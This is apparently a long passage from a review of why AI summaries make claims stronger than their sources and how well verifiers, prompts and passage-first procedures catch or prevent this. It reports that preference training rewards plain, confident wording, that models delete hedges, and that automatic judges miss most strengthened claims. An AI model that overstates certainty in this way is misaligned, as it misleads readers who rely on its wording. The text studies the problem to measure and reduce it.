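After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters choose the better of two answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, this process will teach the main model to leave them out.

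Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a bias at each stage. They first asked versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 multiple-choice questions and told them to express how certain they were. Models without preference training used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models with it used more expressions of certainty. In GPT-3, the change appeared only in the version with preference training, not in an earlier version trained on examples of good answers. The two Llama 2 versions differed in both kinds of training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each kind.

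They then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with answers worded in different ways. Plain wording such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording scored 0.82, and hedged wording such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

The preference datasets used to train that reward model showed a much smaller bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Raters seem to have slightly favored plain statements, and the reward model apparently made that preference much stronger.

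A preference for plain statements is enough to strengthen a summary, because readers take plain statements as confident. In another of the study's experiments, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI's answer after seeing only its opening words. When the opening was plain or emphatic, they relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time. When it was hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

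This explanation accounts for a model deleting "may" better than it accounts for one changing "we show" to "our analysis proves". It also comes from question answering, where a hedge expresses doubt about the model's own answer, and a rater who knows the capital of France can reasonably mark down "I'm not sure, maybe Paris". In a summary, the hedge expresses the source's doubt. One of the preference collections consists of rated summaries, but Zhou and colleagues report only pooled results. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Belem and colleagues suggest preference training as a possible cause of their results, but acknowledge that studies like this one don't establish it for rewriting. A direct test would compare a model's paraphrases of the same hedged sentences before and after preference training.

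Preference training could also teach a model to hedge too much if the raters rewarded caution. The AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study gave higher scores to paragraphs with unsupported qualifications, so a model trained on such scores would learn to add them. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to hedge too much this way, but that is speculation.

### The model's own opinion

Training may bias a model toward one position on a topic, and that position might replace the source's in the summary. The model would then strengthen claims that match the position and weaken claims that conflict with it.

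Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings in their dataset. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each claim and how certain they were, combined the two answers into one score, and compared it with the change in certainty when the model rewrote the claim. The rank correlation was about −0.1, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated. There was therefore almost no relationship, and the slight one they found was the opposite of what this explanation implies.

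This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out. A model's answers to questions about a claim may not reflect what influences its wording. Also, all the claims came from research papers, so the models may have agreed with most of them, which would leave too little variation to detect a correlation easily.

A related possibility is that familiar phrasing matters more than opinion. A model has probably read many sentences about vitamin D or antibiotics, and it may fall back on their usual wording when it rewrites a new finding. But it can't have read about a particular patient's chest X-ray. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a reason certainty changed less often in radiology, but radiology's different writing conventions would explain that equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have models summarize invented findings written in the style of a scientific paper.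 If familiar phrasing is the cause, models should change these less than real findings.

### Further training on scientific papers

Some developers train general models further on research papers to make them more useful to scientists. Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven such scientific models with the general models they were built on. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts.

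The study has an "overclaim" category, but overclaiming has no established measure, so the study uses two substitutes. One is an automatic score from 1 to 6 for how certain the wording sounds. The other is the model's internal confidence, based on the probability it gave each word or part of a word as it wrote. The table converts this confidence to a typical probability. Each cell lists the general model first and the scientific model second.

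| Scientific model | Certainty of wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 4.77 → 4.82 | 85% → 80% |
| SciTulu 70B | 4.79 → 4.80 | 81% → 84% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 4.787 → 4.793 | 70% → 69% |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 4.78 → 4.75 | 89% → 84% |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 4.81 → 4.79 | 89% → 90% |
| S1-Base 8B | 4.85 → 4.91 | 91% → 87% |
| S1-Base 32B | 4.83 → 4.85 | 86% → 90% |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are "internally less confident yet linguistically more assertive". That is true of the two groups overall, but only three of the seven pairs (SciTulu 7B, OpenScholar and S1-Base 8B) show both changes. The difference in wording is also tiny, with medians of 4.869 for the scientific models and 4.837 for the general ones. With thousands of paragraphs, a difference too small for any reader to notice can still be statistically significant.

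The wording score is doubtful. It comes from a tool by Pei and Jurgens, and when Belem and colleagues tested related classifiers by the same developers, most showed little or no agreement with people's judgments of which of two sentences sounded more certain.

The proposed explanation is that models pick up the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. But researchers also hedge often, so training on their papers could just as easily have made models more cautious. The concepts in the study came mostly from highly cited review articles, and firm wording is often appropriate for well-established material. Most of the models also wrote from memory, so the study can't show whether scientific training makes a model strengthen the claims in a source it is given.

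### Citations added after the sentence

A search assistant may write a sentence from memory and then look for a page to cite, as some systems are designed to do. The sentence would be as firm as the model's memory of the subject, regardless of any hedges on the page.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether this can also happen when a model has the pages before it starts writing. They used one model, Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. They gave it a question and five short Wikipedia passages, and by default it wrote an answer without citations, then a version with them.

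The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that didn't otherwise support the answer. Then they asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it before, and 55% if it had cited the passage for something else. The "up to 57%" in the paper's abstract is therefore a rate for planted text, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were added after the fact.

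The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, since other passages could have supplied them. There is also some reason to cite a relevant passage once the answer has been added to the end of it, which may be why relevant passages were cited far more often than random ones.

The experiment also didn't measure strengthening, but Wallat and colleagues propose that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model's statement or the evidence behind it should change too. To apply this condition to strengthening, a researcher could replace "may reduce" with "reduces" in a retrieved page and see whether the answer becomes firmer. If the answer stays the same, its wording probably didn't come from the page.

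Late citation might explain some of the unsupported statements in Google's AI Overviews, as Agnoli and colleagues suggest. But it can't explain strengthening in plain paraphrasing, where the model is given only the source sentence and the task involves no citations.

### What experiments have tested

The strongest experimental evidence is about the kind of text a user asks for. Belem and colleagues gave five models the same findings with two different instructions, and all five changed the certainty of the findings more often when asked for news than when asked for a paraphrase. Neither this experiment nor their experiment without randomness shows that models learned to do this from exaggerated journalism. To establish that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such text.

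The planted-phrase study was also an experiment, but it measured which page the model cited, so the link between late citation and stronger claims remains a conjecture. The role of preference training in summaries is also a conjecture. Zhou and colleagues compared models at successive stages of training, which is close to an experiment, but they tested only questions and answers. Abu Ahmad and colleagues made a similar comparison for scientific training, but the models differed in their training methods and data, and the measured effect on wording was very small.

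The evidence that cutting words or the model's own opinion causes strengthening is only correlational, and the correlation is clear for cutting words but almost absent for opinion. None of the six causes readily explains why most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested widened conclusions more often when asked to be accurate.

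## Can automatic checkers detect a strengthened claim?

A second program, called a verifier, could catch a strengthened claim by comparing the model's sentence with its source, whatever caused the change. Most of the citation audits already rely on one. A deleted hedge seems easy to catch. Someone can accept that a drug may cause headaches and still deny that it does, so "may cause" does not support "causes". A verifier that applied the definition of support strictly would always reject the stronger sentence.

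### How the checkers work

An entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of short texts. People labeled each pair by whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a passage and a sentence, the classifier estimates the probability of each label. If the probability of "implies" is above a cutoff, the sentence counts as implied by the passage.

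Other small verifiers are trained on examples of good and bad support. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) trained AttrScore on simulated errors and existing data from related tasks. *MiniCheck* (2024) used realistic factual errors generated by GPT-4 to train a small model to check every fact in a sentence and combine information from several sentences of the source. The model has only 770 million parameters, but it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. A verifier trained this way may miss kinds of error that were rare in its training data, and deleted hedges could easily be rare in data built around wrong facts.

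A large language model can also use written criteria to judge a sentence against a passage, without special training. The criteria can mention deleted hedges, though the model may apply them loosely. In the AttrScore study, GPT-4 was right about 85% of the time on answers from Microsoft's Bing. GPT-4 also generated those answers, which the researchers warn may have inflated the result. *AttributionBench* (2024), a benchmark for such checkers, found the task still very challenging for GPT-4 and for a version of GPT-3.5 trained to do it.

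Small verifiers can't process a long page at once, so a common solution is to cut the page into overlapping pieces and accept a sentence if any piece supports it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used pieces of 600 characters, about 100 words. They warn that checking only the beginning of a passage inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations several-fold. But when support from any piece is enough, a sentence can pass because it matches the strongest statement on the page, even if another piece qualifies that statement. If an abstract says that a drug reduces pain and the discussion adds that it may do so only in mild cases, the unhedged claim passes on the abstract alone.

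### Seven judges and a deleted hedge

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, using the seven kinds of small edit that make a claim broader or stronger. They kept the 246 edited pairs in which most human readers had noticed the intended change. For comparison, they added 96 pairs with harmless changes to formatting, word order or formality.

Each judge graded how well each sentence's claim fitted its evidence, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts. They chose each judge's cutoff so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. Otherwise, a judge that changed its verdict at random would look very sensitive.

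On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits, but it changed for only 31.9% of the real ones.

| Edit | Type | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthened | Scope | 44.5% |
| Domain extended | Scope | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Past observation made a standing fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Population widened | Scope | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
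| Hedge deleted | Strength | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | | 5.5% |

The judges missed nearly four in five deleted hedges, even though most human readers had recognized that every one of these deletions strengthened the claim. Chen and colleagues had predicted this before running the experiment, reasoning that a deletion leaves no word for a judge to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judges missed added intensifiers such as "substantially" almost as often, and those are plainly visible.

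All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, with averages of 38.3% and 26.2%, although the difference was only 0.3 points for Llama 4 Scout. The two types overlapped, however, because the judges detected removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues report that grouping the edits by whether they change an explicit limit or a word of degree or certainty fits the results slightly better. This supports the view that dropping a condition widens a claim, but seven edits are too few to establish it.

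The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of the real edits and half of the strength edits. But it gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time when asked again. Llama 4 Scout was consistent but detected only 9.3% of the real edits. The other five judges were also small or inexpensive models, so the averages don't show what the strongest models can do.

Another model checked the edits used to build the test. Its notes suggest that checkers may miss strengthened claims because they detect the new wording but treat the meaning as unchanged. The model classified 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits as claiming more than the original sentence, though no person had confirmed these edits. In an earlier version of the process, it rejected all 12 strength edits, and each of its notes mentioned the change but described it as unimportant.

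Checkers may miss strengthened claims partly because people use "supported" in different senses. Chen and colleagues call both sentences in each of their pairs supported and treat overreach as a separate fault. Under the strict definition, the stronger sentence is unsupported. A verifier that has learned the looser meaning will pass a strengthened claim whenever its facts match the source.

Two other studies suggest that certainty has only a weak influence on automatic comparisons. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that adding hedges to claims significantly shifted a verifier's confidence, while making them sound more certain had a weaker effect. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. A version of "Alice is an admin" that attributed the claim to someone else had a similarity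 of 0.95 to the plain statement, while an equally confident paraphrase had a similarity of 0.90. A simple classifier could still separate hedged from confident versions perfectly using the same embeddings, so they contained information about the hedge that the similarity score barely reflected.

### Tests of stronger judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the minimal-edit test with a frontier model, but researchers have tested stronger judges more broadly. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the human-labeled benchmark released with *MiniCheck*. They instructed the model to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, or "over-scoped or embellished".

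GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the 198 unsupported claims, or 13.1% with more reasoning. The paper's other figures imply that the model also rejected about 27% of the 297 supported claims. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because annotators looking mainly for wrong facts could have passed claims that were too broad. The benchmark doesn't label deleted hedges separately, so the result can't show how many of them the model would catch.

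The study also compared GPT-6 Astra with jev, a specialized commercial model that cost 187 times less to run. Balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, was 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3% for jev. But jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims. Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can therefore accept very different numbers of unsupported claims.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They altered about 60% of the claims in a long report using 19 kinds of edit, including overgeneralization and exaggeration. In one example, they changed a claim to say that the Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited textbook says it is infinite. For every kind of edit, eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected about 86% or more of the altered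 claims.

That doesn't show that the judges noticed the edits, because a judge could reject an exaggerated claim whose cited page never supported even the original. Only 18.4% of the citations in the report supported their claims, although about 40% of the claims were unaltered, so many of the unaltered claims must have had poor sources. The same was probably true of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing verdicts before and after the edit. None of the 19 edits deleted a hedge, either.

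The judges in Leung and colleagues' test also rejected 18% to 47% of the good citations. The test used the same evaluation method as Onweller and colleagues' audit of deep research systems. If the judge in that audit was similarly strict, the audit's support rates are too low.

Legal citations offer a cleaner test, although the errors are wrong page numbers rather than stronger wording. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed only the page number, so each still pointed to the right case. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning missed 40% of these errors in court opinions and 18% in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 63% in court opinions, though it wrongly flagged only 4% of the valid citations. The models missed errors because the wrong pages discussed the same topic.

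Verma then told the models explicitly to verify support on the cited page. They caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but also flagged more valid citations. Some of the original misses may not have been mistakes, since legal analysts agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Still, the result is a bad sign for detecting strengthened claims, because a model that can mistake a shared topic for support should more easily miss a one-word change from the source.

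Capable models do understand hedges when a decision depends on them. In a test from *Manufactured Confidence*, models had to decide whether to grant someone access based on a hedged statement that the person was an administrator. GPT-5.4 never granted access when the statement said "probably", "may" or "might", while smaller models sometimes did. "Reportedly" was a much weaker warning, and models granted access in 68% to 81% of cases. Noticing that a hedge has been removed is harder than responding to one that is present, but the test suggests that the difficulty is not in understanding the words.

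### Asking about strength directly

When asked whether a passage supports a sentence, a judge has to decide how much a small difference between them matters. Asking directly about certainty avoids that decision. Belem and colleagues did this by having a judge compare the certainty expressed in two texts. Researchers have also tried grading claims against a whole body of evidence.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, argue that checking citations one at a time misses conclusions that are stronger than the evidence as a whole. Every source cited for a claim may support part of it, while other sources in the report limit or contradict it. Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches all the documents the report cites twice, first for evidence supporting each conclusion and then for exceptions, conditions and opposing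 results. It groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5.

One conclusion was that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a shared model on dissimilar data from several institutions. The cited research showed that the technique reduces the problem, but that performance still falls as the data become less alike. The claim scored 5. An ordinary verifier could easily have passed it, because the sources do report an improvement.

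A score of 3 or more means the overstatement is material. On four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol reached that score, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These are among the few figures on overstatement in current research systems, but they cover only the reports' main conclusions. The judge also comes from OpenAI, so it could favor that company's systems.

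Two people scored 73 of the claims to check the judge. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them almost as often, at 56% and 93%. But when the judge found a material overstatement, that person agreed only 62% of the time. The method can reveal a large difference between two systems, but a person still needs to check any individual sentence it flags.

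*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to classify each claim as fully, partly or not supported by its quotations. When support fell short, the judge also labeled the problem as one of causation, scope or strength. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of claims, depending on the model tested. For most models, they supported the vast majority of claims at least partly.

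Two other judges agreed fairly well with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.79 and 0.65, corrected for chance), but judges can agree because they miss the same problems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict for only 14% of the strength edits. The clinical study may therefore have counted too few strength problems, although the task in Chen's experiment was different and asking explicitly about strength may help.

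### One set of answers and several error rates

Goo and colleagues applied five verifiers to answers that four open models had written from scientific papers. The verifiers judged between about 3% and 18% of citations unsupported. Some of that range comes from differences between the answers, since the lowest figure is for models working without a research system. But the verifiers also differed when checking the same 300 cited sentences. AttrScore flagged 4.3% as unsupported, GPT-4o 6.7% and an entailment classifier 17.7%.

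The verifiers also flagged different sentences. Those percentages correspond to 13, 20 and 53 sentences, and the published agreement figures imply that AttrScore and GPT-4o both flagged only 5 of the same sentences. These two verifiers agreed on most of the sample because both accepted nearly every sentence.

The researchers measured the verifiers' errors on 208 pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and passages that people had labeled. AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% of the supported claims and rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. If each checked 1,000 citations, 100 of them unsupported, and made errors at the same rates, AttrScore would accept 46 unsupported citations and reject 90 supported ones, while GPT-4o would accept 8 unsupported citations and reject 486 supported ones.

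| | AttrScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Supported citations wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 486 |
| Unsupported citations correctly flagged, out of 100 | 54 | 92 |
| Total flagged | 144 | 578 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 16% |

Of the citations, 10% were unsupported, but an audit using AttrScore would report 14.4%, and one using GPT-4o would report 57.8%. AttrScore comes closer only because the 46 unsupported citations it missed partly offset its false alarms.

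These error rates can't be applied directly to the answers that the open models wrote. GPT-4o accepted 93.3% of the 300 sampled citations. At its SciFact rates, 46% for supported claims and 8% for unsupported ones, it could have accepted at most 46% of them. It must therefore have accepted supported citations much more often in the sample than it accepted supported claims in SciFact. The same calculation rules out the SciFact rates for the other two verifiers. The SciFact claims may be harder to match to their passages than the models' answers are, since a model given a passage tends to reuse its wording.

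This weakens one of Goo and colleagues' explanations, that most of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. They base it on the low acceptance rates on SciFact, which don't apply to the answers. They may still be right, but the true number of unsupported citations in the answers is unknown.

The verifiers are more similar in ability than they appear from these numbers. AttrScore, GPT-4o and the entailment classifier can each give a score instead of a verdict. For a randomly chosen pair of one supported and one unsupported claim from SciFact, each verifier scored the supported claim higher 87% to 90% of the time. Much of the disagreement about rates therefore comes from the verifiers' different thresholds for accepting a claim.

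### A limit on how many bad citations get through

Goo and colleagues propose choosing that cutoff with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. Their guard needs a verifier that scores each citation from 0 to 1, where a higher score means support is more likely. It also needs a calibration set of citations that people have labeled unsupported.

1. Choose a tolerance $\alpha$, the share of unsupported citations that may go unflagged. A tolerance of 0.1 means catching at least 90%.
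2. Have the verifier score the $n$ unsupported citations in the calibration set, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the cutoff $\tau$ at the score in position $k$, where
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$
and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag every new citation that scores $\tau$ or less.

With 99 calibration scores and a tolerance of 0.1, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cutoff is the 90th lowest score.

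The proof needs only a ranking argument. Take a new unsupported citation of the same kind as the 99. Before anyone sees the scores, nothing sets it apart from the others, so it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. The guard catches it if it lands in one of the first 90 positions and misses it in the last 10. In general,

$$\Pr[s_{\text{new}} \le \tau] \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

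Tied scores can only raise the catch rate, because the guard flags a citation that scores exactly $\tau$. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the verifier, so a poor one still gets the promised catch rate, but it must flag many more good citations to do so.

The extra 1 in the formula matters when labels are scarce. With 25 calibration scores and a 90% target, the rule uses the 24th lowest score. In simulations, it caught 92% of unsupported citations, while an ordinary 90th percentile caught only 85%. With about 200 scores, the difference nearly disappeared.

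The guard also tries to repair a citation before sending it to a person for review. It finds the most similar of the other retrieved passages and moves the citation there if the verifier accepts the match. Otherwise it leaves the sentence in place and marks it as unverified. Most of the claims flagged in real answers had no supporting passage to move the citation to.

### What the guarantee leaves out

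The guaranteed catch rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a lower rate. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since flagging every citation would satisfy it. In the answers that Goo and colleagues checked, a 90% target created little work for a reviewer. It meant flagging 2.5% of citations from models working alone, 3.3% with a literature-review system called OpenScholar and 6.1% with another called PaperQA2.

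But the guard's favorable result depends on an easy calibration set. The unsupported examples in that set paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. Unsupported claims in SciFact averaged 0.50, because their passages discuss the right subject but contradict the claim. The cutoff meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught 37% of these. SciFact violates the method's one assumption, that new unsupported citations resemble those in the calibration set.

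Calibrating on the harder examples restores the 90% catch rate but raises the cutoff from 0.42 to 0.83 and flags about 46% of the citations in the real answers. The new cutoff equals the average score of SciFact's supported claims, so a typical good citation would be close to being flagged. Goo and colleagues consider SciFact close to a worst case and recommend labeling at least 200 citations from the system the guard will check.

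Strengthened claims could be even harder to detect, because they keep almost all of the source's wording. If a verifier scores sentences with a deleted hedge the same as faithful ones, no cutoff can separate them, and catching 90% of the deletions would mean flagging about 90% of the faithful sentences too. The guarantee also covers unsupported citations as a whole, so if one in ten of them had a deleted hedge and no other fault, the guard could miss all of those and still catch 90% overall. A separate calibration set of strengthened claims would prevent this and show how many false alarms catching them would produce. The 130 strength edits that Chen and colleagues' readers confirmed would be enough for a first attempt.

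## Which instructions and writing procedures keep a summary within its source?

Verifiers miss many strengthened claims, so it would be better to keep them out of the summary in the first place. The simplest way to try is to add an instruction to the request. More elaborate procedures change the order of the work, for example by having the model pick out passages from the source before it writes.

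### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee gave six of their ten models three versions of the same request. The first asked only for a summary. The second told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had made models more accurate in an earlier study. The third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts had one.

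| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy request as with the plain one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The average share of generalized conclusions across the six models rose from 53% to 64%. More than half of that rise came from DeepSeek, which produced 41 more generalized conclusions, although the paper's discussion mentions increases of only "up to 15%". Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer of them. The step-by-step request had no clear effect overall, but it helped Llama and hurt DeepSeek, so an instruction that improves one model's summaries may worsen another's.

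Length could explain part of the increase. A summary counts if it contains even one broad claim, so a request that produces longer summaries can raise the total without making individual sentences broader. The regression controls for the model, temperature and repeated tests, but not for length.

### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their requests for paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings: to preserve the meaning of the original text, "Do not hallucinate", and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. With all three in place, the share of paraphrases whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models. For news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instructions removed most of the extra distortion from the news style, but much less of the distortion already present in paraphrases.

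Only the third instruction corrected the tilt towards more certainty. The first two reduced the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than their source from 26.7% to 24.6%. The third brought it down to 19.4%, at which point increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common. About 40% of the outputs still differed from their source, so this helps someone who averages over thousands of summaries more than someone who reads one.

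That remainder may overstate the problem. Some of it is probably noise, because the judge also reported changes in some pairs that were meant to be equally certain. The researchers also told models to avoid copying phrases from the source when paraphrasing, and kept this request when they added the other instructions. Replacing "appears to be" with another expression of the same strength is harder than keeping it. Someone who wants a faithful summary could instead tell the model to keep the source's verbs and hedges, though nobody seems to have tested that.

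### Why a request for accuracy might backfire

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy request makes inaccuracy more likely by mentioning it, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They acknowledge that this is untested and that comparisons with human psychology need caution. Results from Belem and colleagues count somewhat against the explanation. When they added "Do not hallucinate" to their prompt, which also mentions the fault it forbids, slightly fewer paraphrases sounded more certain than the original text.

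Chen and colleagues propose that asking a model for accuracy makes its claims narrower in scope but stronger. They reason that the model will try to sound certain and so drop hedges and stated conditions. Their abstract presents these opposite effects as a result, but the section on this experiment says "Not measured here", because measuring them would require newly generated summaries and a way to score scope and strength separately. They specify in advance that the idea would be refuted if scope and strength moved in the same direction.

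The prediction also fits poorly with the finding it is supposed to explain. The increase in Peters and Chin-Yee's study was mainly in the number of summaries that moved from the past to the present tense. Chen and colleagues classify that change as a widening of scope, but on their account scope should have narrowed. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that the broader claims often kept hedges such as "suggests" and "may", which doesn't look like a general increase in strength.

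A simpler possibility is that "accurate" doesn't specify what a model should do. Some models may respond with a fuller explanation in the present tense, and others with extra caution. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added doubts that its source material did not support. An instruction that names the property to keep, such as the degree of certainty, is less ambiguous.

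Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. The instruction would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which mostly tracks tense. It should also help readers a little, since people take past-tense conclusions to apply less widely. But a summary that says "dulaglutide was safe and effective" would follow the instruction and still go beyond the source.

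### Does less randomness help?

Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and a setting of zero removes that randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for high-stakes work. If half of the summaries had such a conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would have one at zero. The 76% estimate comes from 400 summaries, and its standard error implies a range from about 50% to 88%.

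In contrast, Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion when they tested without randomness than at their usual temperature of 1. They don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases.

The different starting temperatures can't easily explain why the effects go in opposite directions, since both studies lowered the temperature to zero. The choice of models might matter. Llama 3.3 was in both studies and had the largest increase in distortion in the second. But Peters and Chin-Yee's published counts for Llama all come from a temperature of 0.7, so they don't show how it behaved at zero.

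The difference between the measures could explain more. Suppose a source says that a drug "may have reduced" pain, and a model at temperature zero writes "the drug reduced pain". Peters and Chin-Yee's coding would pass this sentence because it is in the past tense, while the certainty judge would count it as a distortion. Changing "was superior" to "is superior" could fail the tense test without sounding more certain. The same summaries could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

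A difference between the tasks could also matter. When a model summarizes an abstract, the most probable wording is often the abstract's own, which keeps the original tense. Belem and colleagues told models to avoid the source's phrases when paraphrasing, so the most probable wording had to differ from the source's. Both explanations are guesses. Scoring one set of summaries on both measures, at both temperatures, would test the first.

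Summaries can contain unsupported claims even when the temperature is zero and the instructions prohibit outside information. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trial records for doctors, patients and insurers under these conditions. The instructions also told the models to say when data were missing. One annotator scored 51 of the outputs on six kinds of fault, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the worst average, 1.55, so at least 45% of the 51 outputs must have scored 1 for them. The study did not test the models without the instructions, so the instructions may still have helped.

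When Williams then gave the models ten related research abstracts as background, the share of sentences that an entailment classifier accepted rose by 1.3 percentage points. With 1,800 summaries in each condition, that difference was statistically clear, but it is too small to matter much to a reader.

### Selecting passages before writing

A model given an instruction can still write first and find support later. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model find the support before it writes.

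1. The model copies out the passages that matter for the summary or question. A program looks for each one in the source documents and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time. It sees the next group of passages, marked within their documents, and the sentences it has already written.

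In symbols, the model looks for the sentence $s_{i+1}$ that maximizes

$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i, C_{i+1}),$$

where $C_{i+1}$ is the next group of passages. That group also becomes the sentence's citation, so there is no separate search for one.

The researchers used Google's Gemini to test a version that merges the last two steps. They compared this version with the ordinary procedure from ALCE, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Human annotators judged the results.

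| Task | Procedure | Sentences with full support | Fluency, out of 5 | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing several news articles | Ordinary | 89.3% | 4.7 | | 47 |
| Summarizing several news articles | Passages first | 79.9% | 4.9 | | 22 |
| Answering questions | Ordinary | 87.6% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 59 |
| Answering questions | Passages first | 94.4% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 35 |

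The clearest gain from selecting passages first was in checking time, which fell by about half for the news summaries and 40% for the answers. Support improved for the answers but got worse for the news summaries. The support comparison favors the ordinary procedure, because a whole document is more likely than a short passage to contain support for a sentence. In the automatic evaluation, 27% of the ordinary procedure's sentences on the question task had no citation. Its human score of 87.6% is too high for that many sentences to have been counted as failures, so the advantage of selecting passages first was probably larger on this task than the scores show.

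The annotators found 109 sentences that the selected passages did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the passage or the next one. The model's input included the text around each passage, and the model evidently used some of it. Giving the model only the passages would prevent this, but it would also remove context needed to interpret them.

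The procedure can also drop a limit in the first step, when the model selects passages. Slobodkin and colleagues wanted the passages to be short, down to parts of sentences, without "non-essential details", but a hedge or a time period can easily look non-essential. If the model selects only "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" from the dulaglutide conclusion, it loses the 26-week time period before it starts writing. Extending the passages to whole sentences raised the support score from an automatic verifier, and it would also keep most hedges attached to their claims.

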